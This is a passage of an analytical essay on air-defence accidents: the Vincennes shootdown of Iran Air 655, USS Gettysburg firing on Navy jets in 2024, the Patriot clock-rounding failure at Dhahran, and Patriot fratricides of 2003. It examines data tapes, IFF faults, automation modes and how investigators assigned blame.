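At about 06:50 the identification supervisor announced a Mode II reply with the code 1100. Only military aircraft answer in Mode II, and US intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters, which Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. Another sailor tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screen. In the same minute one of the ship's guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

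At 06:51 the officer advising the captain on air defence told the regional commander that he intended to engage the F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. Someone in the room jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge it. He let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark because his electronic warfare operators had detected no fighter radar.

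In the last minute, a petty officer serving as tactical information coordinator read out ranges and altitudes on the internal circuit whenever it was free. He reported that the altitude was falling. Rogers turned the key at 06:54. Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, about seven minutes after the radar first detected it.

### What the tapes recorded

The Pentagon at first repeated what the crew believed. Crowe told the press that the aircraft had been outside its air corridor and diving at more than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares each claim with Fogarty's contrary finding.

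Data recorded aboard the ship itself overturned these claims. A courier took the Aegis data tapes to a Navy laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, where analysts recovered the aircraft's track second by second and, for most console operators, which buttons they had pressed. The head of the laboratory's Aegis office rated the data as good as any his analysts had worked with.

| | What the crew reported or remembered | What the tapes recorded |
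|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 | Mode III only, code 6760, the one the control tower had assigned |
| Altitude near launch | About 7,800 feet and descending | 12,950 feet and climbing |
| Speed near launch | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Course | Veering towards the Montgomery | Between 202 and 211 degrees throughout |

Testimony from USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, supported the tapes' record of the aircraft's transponder code and climb. The aircraft's own altitude signal, which Aegis received separately from its radar measurements, also supported the tapes.

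Fogarty found that the ranges and altitudes passed to Rogers had been correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, so the error arose in about the last minute. Three other sailors agreed with the coordinator that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe doubted that they had reached that view independently, since they had time to influence one another. The ship sent a message that same day reporting the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, with a speed of 445 knots, and interviews began three days later. Fogarty traced one sailor's memory of 7,800 feet to a real reading, taken 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

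The tapes had one important gap. The analysts could not extract data from the display system that Rogers and his two main advisers used, so the record does not show what the three men had selected on their consoles.

### Where the military code came from

Fogarty had a good explanation for the false Mode II code. The remote control indicator showed replies from one patch of sky, which an operator had to move by hand. The identification supervisor hooked Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship on his screen, but the patch stayed over the airfield. Radio waves were travelling unusually far that morning in a layer of air just above the sea, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered the ship's query. The supervisor would then have attributed its reply to the airliner.

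Fogarty could not identify which parked aircraft, if any, had replied. But the main computers, which attached every reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II reply from Flight 655, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft that could send one. The crew had the wrong code on one device and the right code on another, and the equipment did not alert them to the conflict.

Crowe did not consider the error critical, since an attacker might send a civilian code or none at all. That is a fair point about what a captain could safely conclude from a civilian code, but it does not address the effect of the false report. According to General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, the air-defence team was convinced from the moment of that report that the aircraft was an F-14.

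### The track number that changed

The airliner's track number also changed during the flight. In Fogarty's timeline, the Vincennes first reported it over the data link as track 4474, and seven operators hooked (selected) it under that number, but soon afterwards it appears as track 4131. The executive summary uses 4131 from the start. The published text, which has many deletions, does not explain the change.

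Ding describes a possible explanation by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, who reconstructed the events in a 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. When two ships detect the same aircraft, each may give it its own number, so it would appear twice on a shared picture. Aegis therefore compares the tracks, keeps one number and frees the other. In Dotterway's reconstruction, the Sides had entered the airliner as 4131, and Aegis adopted that number automatically. The old number, 4474, then went to a US Navy plane landing on an aircraft carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A sailor who still thought of the airliner as 4474 and queried that number would have received accurate data about the descending Navy plane instead.

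Fogarty's timeline confirms part of this. At 06:52 an operator hooked track number 4474 for five seconds and got data for an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The crew reported almost the same speed, 445 knots, for the airliner, whose recorded speed never exceeded 385 knots before the missile hit.

The rest is inference, because the published timeline doesn't show that the coordinator who called out the falling altitudes queried 4474 after the change. Anyone who did would also have had to overlook a range of 110 miles. *The Vincennes Incident* (Roberts and Dotterway, 1995) used the unclassified part of Fogarty's data to explore how far the mix-up "could have been a factor". Fogarty concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred, on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. This does not rule out Dotterway's account, in which 4474 belonged first to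 one aircraft and then to another. A complete list of the queries on 4474 would probably settle the matter, because the tapes recorded what the coordinator's console had selected.

Fogarty suggested simpler explanations for the altitude reports. The coordinator may have read out only the range, which was falling, and his listeners may have mistaken it for altitude. Or he may have confused the two figures on his display.

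### Stress and expectation

Because the testimony disagreed sharply with the tapes, Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. On their advice, he concluded that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. After hearing the Mode II report, the coordinator appears to have distorted later information to fit an attack by an F-14. The specialists called this "scenario fulfillment".

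Rogers had organised his crew in a way that made the error harder to catch. He had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside his own, where the officer advised him, coordinated air defence for other ships and spoke on the radio. A less experienced officer took over the ship's own air-defence desk, and the coordinator became its leader in practice. Crist criticised the senior adviser for passing on the reports of a descent without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown a climb. The adviser explained that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. This differs from the usual fear about automated air defence, which the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 would also raise, that operators trust the system too much.

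The commanders disagreed about whether the errors had changed the outcome. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal" and issued the adviser a letter of censure. Crowe thought this one report was unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label, Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft flying straight at him from a military airfield and ignoring his warnings. He held Iran mainly responsible because it had allowed an airliner to fly into a gun battle. The secretary of defense, Frank Carlucci, had Crist's letter withdrawn.

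Fogarty's findings weaken Crowe's argument. He judged that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the Aegis computers. Officers on the Sides had similar data, and two of them recalled identifying the aircraft as a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. The captain of the Sides judged it no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Sides was not in the gun battle and the airliner was not flying towards it.

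### How far the design was to blame

Before the Navy published the report, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described leaked findings that blamed the sailors rather than Aegis. Fogarty wrote that the system performed excellently and "functioned as designed". That is true of the radar and the recorded track, but it does not show that the design suited a crew under attack.

Ding argues that it did not. He interviewed Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such equipment, and in the 1970s he urged his managers to add an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. They replied that display space was limited, that more data could overload the crew, and that the radar's broad vertical beam would make the rate unreliable. His supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for the indicator.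 Jaffe recalled that RCA would send the Navy a requirements document and then get only one meeting, a few hours long, to discuss it. Ding also thinks Aegis should have alerted operators whenever it changed a track number.

He also cites evidence from before the shootdown. Between September 1987 and March 1988, GAO auditors interviewed officials about how the Pentagon tested weapons, and found that crews in Aegis trials could guess the direction, timing and type of the mock attacks. Hindsight cannot have influenced those interviews, but predictable mock attacks are only loosely related to mistaking an airliner for a fighter. The Vincennes crew had even practised picking out attacking aircraft from normal air traffic, in an exercise near the Philippines two months before the shootdown.

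Jaffe's indicator might have helped the coordinator, who was supposed to be reading altitudes. It could have helped the senior adviser only if it appeared on the large screens, because he did not look at his small one. Ding's argument about the displays is therefore stronger than his argument that a different way of buying software would have prevented the shootdown. Jaffe's managers had technical objections that more meetings with sailors might not have overcome.

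The Navy's commanders accepted more criticism of the design than "functioned as designed" suggests. Fogarty recommended displaying altitude on the large screens and finding a way for the IFF device to follow a hooked track. Crowe wanted the Navy to consider also showing "ascending" or "descending" on those screens, which is close to what Jaffe had proposed. Fogarty also recommended studying stress and including mock airliners in training exercises. Carlucci added psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and no one was disciplined.

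### Gettysburg fires on its own side's jets

In December 2024 the Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been attacking ships in the Red Sea for more than a year. The cruiser had reached the area three days before the shootdown and had spent seven of the previous 45 days operating with the rest of the group. Its crew took no part in planning the carrier's air strikes on Yemen on 21 December. Several sailors in the combat information centre did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

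The ship's equipment had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators who found frequent faults in the IFF system. Old replies stayed on the screen, some replies did not appear, and others failed to match the tracks on the network ships use to share radar data. Link 16, which ships and aircraft use to exchange positions, had also degraded. Air Force Times reported that it was down for about three hours on the evening of the strikes.

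The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the crew had expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. As the jets came back to the carrier, a new watch took over in the cruiser's combat information centre. Its members did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The crew had also reduced the cruiser's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the firing. The radar on the patrol aircraft overhead was faulty too. Sailors on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, so when two returning F/A-18s appeared as "unknown", they took them for cruise missiles.

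The Gettysburg fired at the first jet at about 23:25 Greenwich time on 21 December, which was already the 22nd in the Red Sea. The jet's two crew members watched the launch and assumed the target was a drone. They ejected when the missile turned towards them, and rescuers later picked them up. The second jet's crew saw the explosion and then another missile coming at them. They lit their afterburners and were considering ejecting when its motor burned out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

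### Who and what the Navy blamed

The Navy published a redacted version of its investigation on 4 December 2025. Investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. He had lost situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. According to Air Force Times, they also blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This resembles the explanation in the Vincennes case, but the Gettysburg's crew held a false belief about their equipment as well as about the aircraft.

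The investigators assigned responsibility well beyond the captain, finding that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff wrote in his endorsement that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its limited proficiency.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), listed a lack of joint training, of cohesion in the group and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (sailors speaking up when something is wrong). It gave little sign of the equipment faults and did not mention IFF. The Aviationist reported that no mechanical failures had contributed, although its account includes the IFF and radar malfunctions. That claim is hard to defend, because a working IFF system would probably have marked both jets as friendly.

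Navy officials were more open at a press briefing, where they told reporters, including one from TWZ, that the IFF fault had affected ships throughout the fleet and that the Navy had identified Aegis software problems that put crews at risk in combat. Since the shootdown, the Navy had spent more than $55 million on corrections and started 15 training initiatives.

### Two inquiries, opposite verdicts

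The Navy cleared Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, in 1988 and declared his ship's equipment sound, but in 2025 it blamed the captain of the Gettysburg while acknowledging that the equipment was faulty. The later investigators reasoned that the Gettysburg's captain could have understood and reduced the known faults before he had to make a decision. Rogers had no such warning, and he was also in a gun battle. The two findings can still seem inconsistent, because Rogers could have learned the airliner's true altitude by having someone read it again, whereas the Gettysburg's screens showed friendly jets as unknown.

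Outsiders can check the Vincennes verdict more easily than the Gettysburg one. Fogarty published times, ranges and altitudes from the tapes, so Dotterway could use those figures to challenge part of his account. The published reporting on the Gettysburg relies mainly on quotations from the aircrew, the watch team and the investigators' conclusions. The Washington Times reported that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly. The verdict on the captain depends on what those data points were and whether they appeared on a screen he was using. The Navy has not said what disciplinary action it took. It replaced the captain in January 2025 after a standard two-year tour, so his departure may not have been a punishment.

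The software corrections should make false "unknown" labels less common, but they will not necessarily help a crew recognise one. An aircraft can appear as unknown because it did not answer the IFF query or because the ship failed to process its answer. The new watch on the Gettysburg had no reason to suspect a processing failure.

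## The Patriot clock error at Dhahran, 1991

On the evening of 25 February 1991, the crew of a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, saw no target on their screens while an Iraqi Scud missile flew into the area they were defending. Its warhead hit a warehouse that the US Army was using as a barracks, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 98, more than any other Iraqi attack of the Gulf War.

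The battery's computer detected the Scud and then discarded it, without any human command, because of a timing error of about a third of a second. The error is simple enough to calculate by hand, but people still disagree about what caused the disaster.

### How the battery looked for a missile

A Patriot battery had one radar, a control station and eight launchers. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the radar first searched its entire beam. When it detected an object that resembled a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be at the next look and processed only the radar returns from a window around that spot, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it in the same way. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016) explains that if the gate was empty, the computer treated the first detection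 as false.

To predict an object's next position, the computer multiplies the object's velocity by the time since the last detection and adds the result to the last known position. If a missile is flying at 2,000 metres per second and the measured time is wrong by a tenth of a second, the computer will search 200 metres from the right place.

Early in the war, soldiers in Patriot units had no part in the decision to fire, and some batteries reacted to targets that did not exist. The units later switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Manual control let a crew hold back a mistaken shot, which mattered again in 2003, when Patriot misclassified allied aircraft. But it did not help a crew shoot at a target the computer had discarded. At Dhahran, other units had warned the crew by voice and data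 link that a missile was coming, but the crew had no target on the screen to engage.

### One tenth in binary

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started and stored the count as a whole number. To convert the count to seconds, the software multiplied it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. It equals 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/256 + 1/512 and so on without end, which in binary is

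0.000110011001100110011001100…

The computer did its arithmetic in registers, small storage areas that held 24 bits each. The stored value of one tenth kept 23 binary places and dropped the rest, probably because the remaining bit held the sign:

0.00011001100110011001100

The missing part is worth about 0.0000000954, so the calculated time fell short by that many seconds at every tick. After 100 hours, the total was:

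100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 ticks × 0.0000000954 seconds = 0.343 seconds

A clock this inaccurate loses about one second every 12 days. Some accounts give the wrong number of binary places. *The Patriot Missile Failure*, for instance, says the software truncated the binary value of one tenth after 24 places, which would produce an error of only 0.13 seconds. Only truncation after 23 places gives GAO's figure of 0.3433 seconds.

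### From seconds to metres

GAO put a Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second. At that speed, an error of 0.3433 seconds moves the range gate by 576 metres, but GAO's table lists 687. The last column below shows each shift recalculated at GAO's quoted speed.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
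| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 576 |

Dividing the metres in GAO's table by the seconds gives very nearly 2,000 metres per second in every row but the first, where the rounding is too coarse to tell. The auditors evidently used that speed, about 4,470 miles per hour, for the table and a lower one in the text, but they did not explain why. The lower figure may be a rough conversion of "Mach 5", while 2,000 metres per second is close to the 4,500 miles per hour that Saǧlam gives as a Scud's upper limit.

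The mismatch does not affect the finding, because the limit on safe running time came from a percentage. Israeli data showed that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, the Army office in Alabama that maintained the software, said the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it reaches 50 percent at 20 hours and 250 percent at 100 hours. Alpha Battery, the battery at Dhahran, had been running for about 100 hours, five times the 20-hour limit.

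Rounding one tenth to the nearest value instead of cutting it off would not have been enough either. It would have made the error a quarter as large, according to *Floating-Point Arithmetic & the Patriot Missile Failure* (2023). After 100 hours, that is 0.086 seconds, or about 170 metres at GAO's higher speed, which is still more than the 137 metres at which the system lost its target.

### Why the error did not cancel

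In July 1992, the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out a gap in GAO's explanation. Predicting a missile's position requires the time between two radar pulses, not the time since the battery was switched on. If both pulse times are slow by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other almost eliminates the error.

Suppose that one pulse returns exactly 100 hours after start-up and the next returns one second later.

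| Conversion used | Earlier pulse (seconds) | Later pulse (seconds) | Calculated interval (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old routine for both | 359,999.6567 | 360,000.6567 | 1.0000 |
| Old routine, then accurate one | 359,999.6567 | 360,001.0000 | 1.3433 |

When the old routine converts the times of both pulses, the one-second interval between them is wrong by about a millionth of a second, which moves the gate by two millimetres. But if a different routine converts each time, the interval includes the whole error built up over 100 hours, and the computer places the gate hundreds of metres too far along the missile's path.

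The Patriot software used both a more accurate and a less accurate conversion of clock time, according to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. The original programmers had written the software in assembly language about 20 years earlier, and others modified it several times during the Gulf conflict to cope with fast ballistic missiles. At least one modification added the more accurate routine. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them, which made a previously harmless error dangerous.

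Skeel learned this through "further inquiries" and does not name his informants, so it is harder to check than the arithmetic. But it explains why running time mattered at all, which GAO's account does not, even though the auditors had examined the assembly code. It may also help explain why the Army had not seen this kind of tracking problem before, although few crews had run their systems for so long.

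Saǧlam accepts Skeel's account but gets its significance wrong. He writes that programmers trying to fix the problem behind the Dhahran failure missed some places in the code, which made the inaccuracy worse. But the Army had Israeli evidence of the drift on 11 February, before it released its fix, so the mixture of corrected and uncorrected code was presumably already in the software. And if Skeel is right, there would have been almost no tracking error without that mixture, so the omission caused the error rather than worsening it.

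A safer design would have subtracted the two tick counts before converting the difference to seconds. Ten ticks would then have come to 0.999999 seconds however long the system had been running.

### What investigators could reproduce

Nobody recorded what Alpha Battery's radar received, so it could not be replayed. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders in Saudi Arabia decided not to use the Army's portable ones because they feared that connecting one could shut the system down.

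Officials at first blamed the Scud. According to the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*, officials at a press briefing pointed to the path of debris from a disintegrating missile, and a senior officer said the missile had been tumbling and so was outside the system's parameters. The Scud did break up on re-entry. A second battery within range was out of action that night.

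By May, Army investigators were blaming a computer failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. In June, William Orr's *Patriot info* (1991), an online summary of an Aviation Week article, reported another explanation, a retired Patriot officer's claim that this Scud had flown faster than the software allowed for. The article also said tests had failed to recreate the conditions.

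The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) reported that the Army investigators called the software error only the most likely explanation and thought nobody would ever know the exact reason for certain. GAO stated the cause without that reservation. Its auditors had read the tracking programs, examined the machine instructions that lost precision and checked the Army's correction by calculation. They also shot down simulated Scuds at the Army's test facility, but did not report reproducing the failure there. They could reproduce the clock error exactly, but had to infer that it made the battery lose this missile.

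The clock explanation is a strong inference. An Army memo put Alpha Battery's running time at 100 hours, and its battalion commander, Major Larry Hollars, could see on a monitor in his bunker that the battery's radar was not tracking the Scud. A record of whether the battery had tracked earlier Scuds normally would have tested the explanation further. Iraq fired two towards Dhahran early on 23 February, when the battery must have been running for at least 36 hours. If it had tracked either of them normally, the clock explanation would be in serious doubt. The Department of Defense's list of attacks records that Patriot crews did not engage the first missile because it posed no threat, and that the second broke up in flight, but it does not record which batteries tracked them.

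It is also uncertain whether a correct clock would have saved the barracks, because a battery that tracked the Scud could still have missed it. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target for only about nine percent of Patriot launches and weaker evidence for another 16 percent. The House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* found little evidence that Patriot had hit more than a few Scuds during the war. These findings partly reflect how little data the Army collected, so they do not give the odds of a hit at Dhahran, but they make it risky to attribute all 28 deaths to the rounding error.

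### Two weeks of warning

The Patriot Project Office received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy but considered the Israeli experience unusual, because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They released corrected software on 16 February. According to a later internal report, the office had attached no significance to the change because "no prior related tracking problems had been seen".

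On 21 February the office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming. The message gave no number of hours. GAO found that officials had never used the Israeli data to calculate the 20-hour limit, although the calculation is short. The Seattle Times reported, from documents released to the Associated Press, that technicians had sent no alert bulletins. GAO's later account is more credible on this point because it describes the message in detail, though the message was too vague to be much use as an alert.

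Alpha Battery must have begun its final run by the afternoon of the same day. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. If the message had told crews to restart every eight hours, they would have kept the shift to 20 percent.

According to Saǧlam, the tapes carrying the corrected software left the United States on 23 February without the highest delivery priority and reached Riyadh the next day. They arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. Once the software arrived, each crew still had to shut its battery down for at least an hour or two to install it.

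### The arithmetic, the use or the warning

The mixed conversion, the long running time and the vague warning all count as causal factors, since changing any one of them would probably have let the battery track the Scud. In *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, Ladkin (2015) tried to go further using formal logic. He asked whether the failure would still have happened if each candidate cause were absent and the world were otherwise as similar as possible to ours. He identified two design faults, the imprecise number and the use of time since start-up where a shorter interval would do. Correcting either would have prevented the miscalculation, and he concluded that causal logic alone cannot rank them.

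Skeel's account complicates Ladkin's second fault, because the program was already subtracting one time from another to get an interval. The error came from converting the two times differently. Ladkin's conclusion about ranking still holds, and it applies equally to choosing between the software and the warning.

The change in how Patriot was used is the weakest candidate for the main cause. Its designers expected it to move around Europe, stay a few hours at each site and shoot at aircraft flying at up to Mach 2. In Saudi Arabia it stood in fixed positions and faced missiles flying at Mach 5. This explains how the fault stayed hidden, much as the Ariane 4's gentler trajectory had hidden the fault that destroyed the first Ariane 5. But Ladkin notes that GAO never says whether the written requirements limited running time. The crew was guarding an air base against missiles that could arrive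 at any hour, and nobody had given them a clear reason to switch the system off.

In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding uses Dhahran to support his argument about how the military buys software. He blames a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and Raytheon, the contractor that wrote its software, and says that a better organisational culture or structure in the Army could not have prevented the failure. There was a disconnect, since the technicians guessed at running times they could have asked about. But his second claim is hard to accept, because the project office belonged to the Army and had the Israeli measurements for ten days before it sent its message. It could have included a specific running time without any change to Raytheon's contract or working methods.

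That missing number deserves more emphasis than the arithmetic error. Saǧlam puts the weapons computer's code at more than a million lines, and programmers working on that much code under wartime deadlines will leave some errors in it. The Army had already found this one and had a remedy that took about 90 seconds.

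## The Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft, 2003

At Dhahran in 1991, a clock error made a Patriot battery's computer discard a real missile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries made the opposite error and fired at missiles that did not exist. Late on 22 March, a US Army battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot radar.

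Much of the public evidence about the causes comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked the laboratory how the shootdowns had happened. Hawley's team concluded that the Army had taught crews to trust software that its own tests had shown to be unreliable. British and American investigators broadly agreed. But the full American reports are classified, and the public accounts differ on how long the Tornado battery's crew had to decide and on what the software did in the F/A-18 case.

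### How Patriot classified a track

Patriot's computer classifies each radar track mainly by comparing its speed, height and path with stored criteria for each kind of target. A ballistic missile falls steeply from a great height at several times the speed of sound. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's transmissions, so it flies towards the battery. Aircraft are usually slower and fly flatter paths. A missing IFF reply also counts towards a hostile classification.

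Programmers based Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many different models available worldwide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. With looser criteria, the system misses fewer real missiles but misidentifies more aircraft, and an aircraft descending towards an airfield near a battery can briefly move much like an anti-radiation missile. The Ministry did not publish the limits used in the criteria.

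### What the two modes left to the crew

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fired only when an operator authorised it, whereas in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it. An operator could also abort a missile in flight. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew could influence the computer's decisions.

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the rules for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission, Safeguard's computer controlled the rest of the battle. That was reasonable for a nuclear war, but Patriot operated lower, in crowded airspace where misidentification was much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

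The 1991 war changed that policy. Ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a crew to handle each step, and Patriot's apparent success against them made the Army confident in the automatic mode. The belief that this mode was safe against missiles lasted until the 2003 shootdowns, although tests had shown that the classification was not always accurate, as Hawley wrote in *Controlling armed robots*, a 2011 letter in Armed Forces Journal.

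In 2003, Patriot was assigned to defend against ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, it had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

### The Tornado

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when the missile hit it at 23:48 Greenwich time.

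The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, its flight met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's display showed a missile heading directly at them. The Tornado did not reply to an IFF query. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The RAF board had the aircraft's data recorder and wreckage, and witness statements from both countries. It concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and that the cockpit might not have warned the crew of it. The ground crew had tested the encrypted reply, called Mode 4, before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

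The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted reply that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board listed the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they would have mattered only if the fault had left the Tornado able to answer in Mode 1, and a complete loss of power would have disabled both modes.

The codes may have been missing because the battery was isolated. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone. The board thought a wider picture of the air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

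*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, an early press account in Government Executive, attributed the shootdown to the Tornado's reported failure to re-enter Kuwait through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The RAF board found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures, but criticised those procedures for not allowing for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

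The public accounts also differ on how long the crew had to decide. The RAF board put the time at about one minute, and thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its soldiers, puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two may have measured different intervals, but neither states when its interval began. The difference affects how much the crew can be blamed, because a minute would have let them watch the track for a while, whereas in ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject the computer's label.

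It is also unclear from the published evidence which mode the battery was in, and therefore whether a soldier ordered the launch or the battery fired automatically and nobody stopped it. The Ministry's summary says the crew launched the missile, whereas Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the automatic mode.

### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf apparently locked on to an Air Force F-16 and prepared to fire, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003). The F-16 fired a HARM, an anti-radiation missile, which destroyed the radar dish but hurt nobody.

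Government Executive reported that the crew had left the battery running automatically while they took cover, and that the radar had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, nobody was at the console to see how the computer had classified the aircraft. The Defense Science Board's summary describes the incident as an American aircraft firing on what its pilot believed was an enemy missile battery, and does not mention a lock-on.

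Both descriptions could be true. But a radar can follow an aircraft without the software classifying it as hostile, and no public record shows how Patriot had classified this one. The incident is therefore weaker evidence of a software error than the two shootdowns are.

OODA Loop (2003) reported that US Central Command said it was looking into a possible software problem but that other explanations were just as likely. A Patriot missile hit the F/A-18 nine days after the F-16 incident.

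### The F/A-18

After the first shootdown, in which the Tornado was lost, Patriot units put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot. This precaution was in place when the second shootdown happened.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer coordinating several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. This was a mode error, which the X-15's pilot probably also made.

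There was no ballistic missile. Hawley says investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The Patriot missile was a PAC-3, a new type that switches on its own seeker near the target. Hawley thinks it looked for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. The F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw the missile coming and tried to dodge it, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

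Hawley's 2007 report and the Defense Science Board's summary instead describe Patriot misclassifying the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. In the 2017 account, the computer tracked an object that did not exist, and the aircraft happened to be near the interceptor's path. The difference matters because tighter classification criteria might prevent misclassification but would not stop interference from creating false tracks. The 2017 account is more detailed, but Hawley does not cite a document for it. If recordings of the battery's radar data exist, replaying them could show whether the F/A-18 had its own track.

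An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it concluded that there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight. Outsiders cannot judge the dispute without knowing what the director's screen showed in the seconds after the launch, and the board's report is classified.

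After this shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the units launched no more missiles in the war. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still had to authorise any Patriot shot.

### False tracks and neighbouring radars

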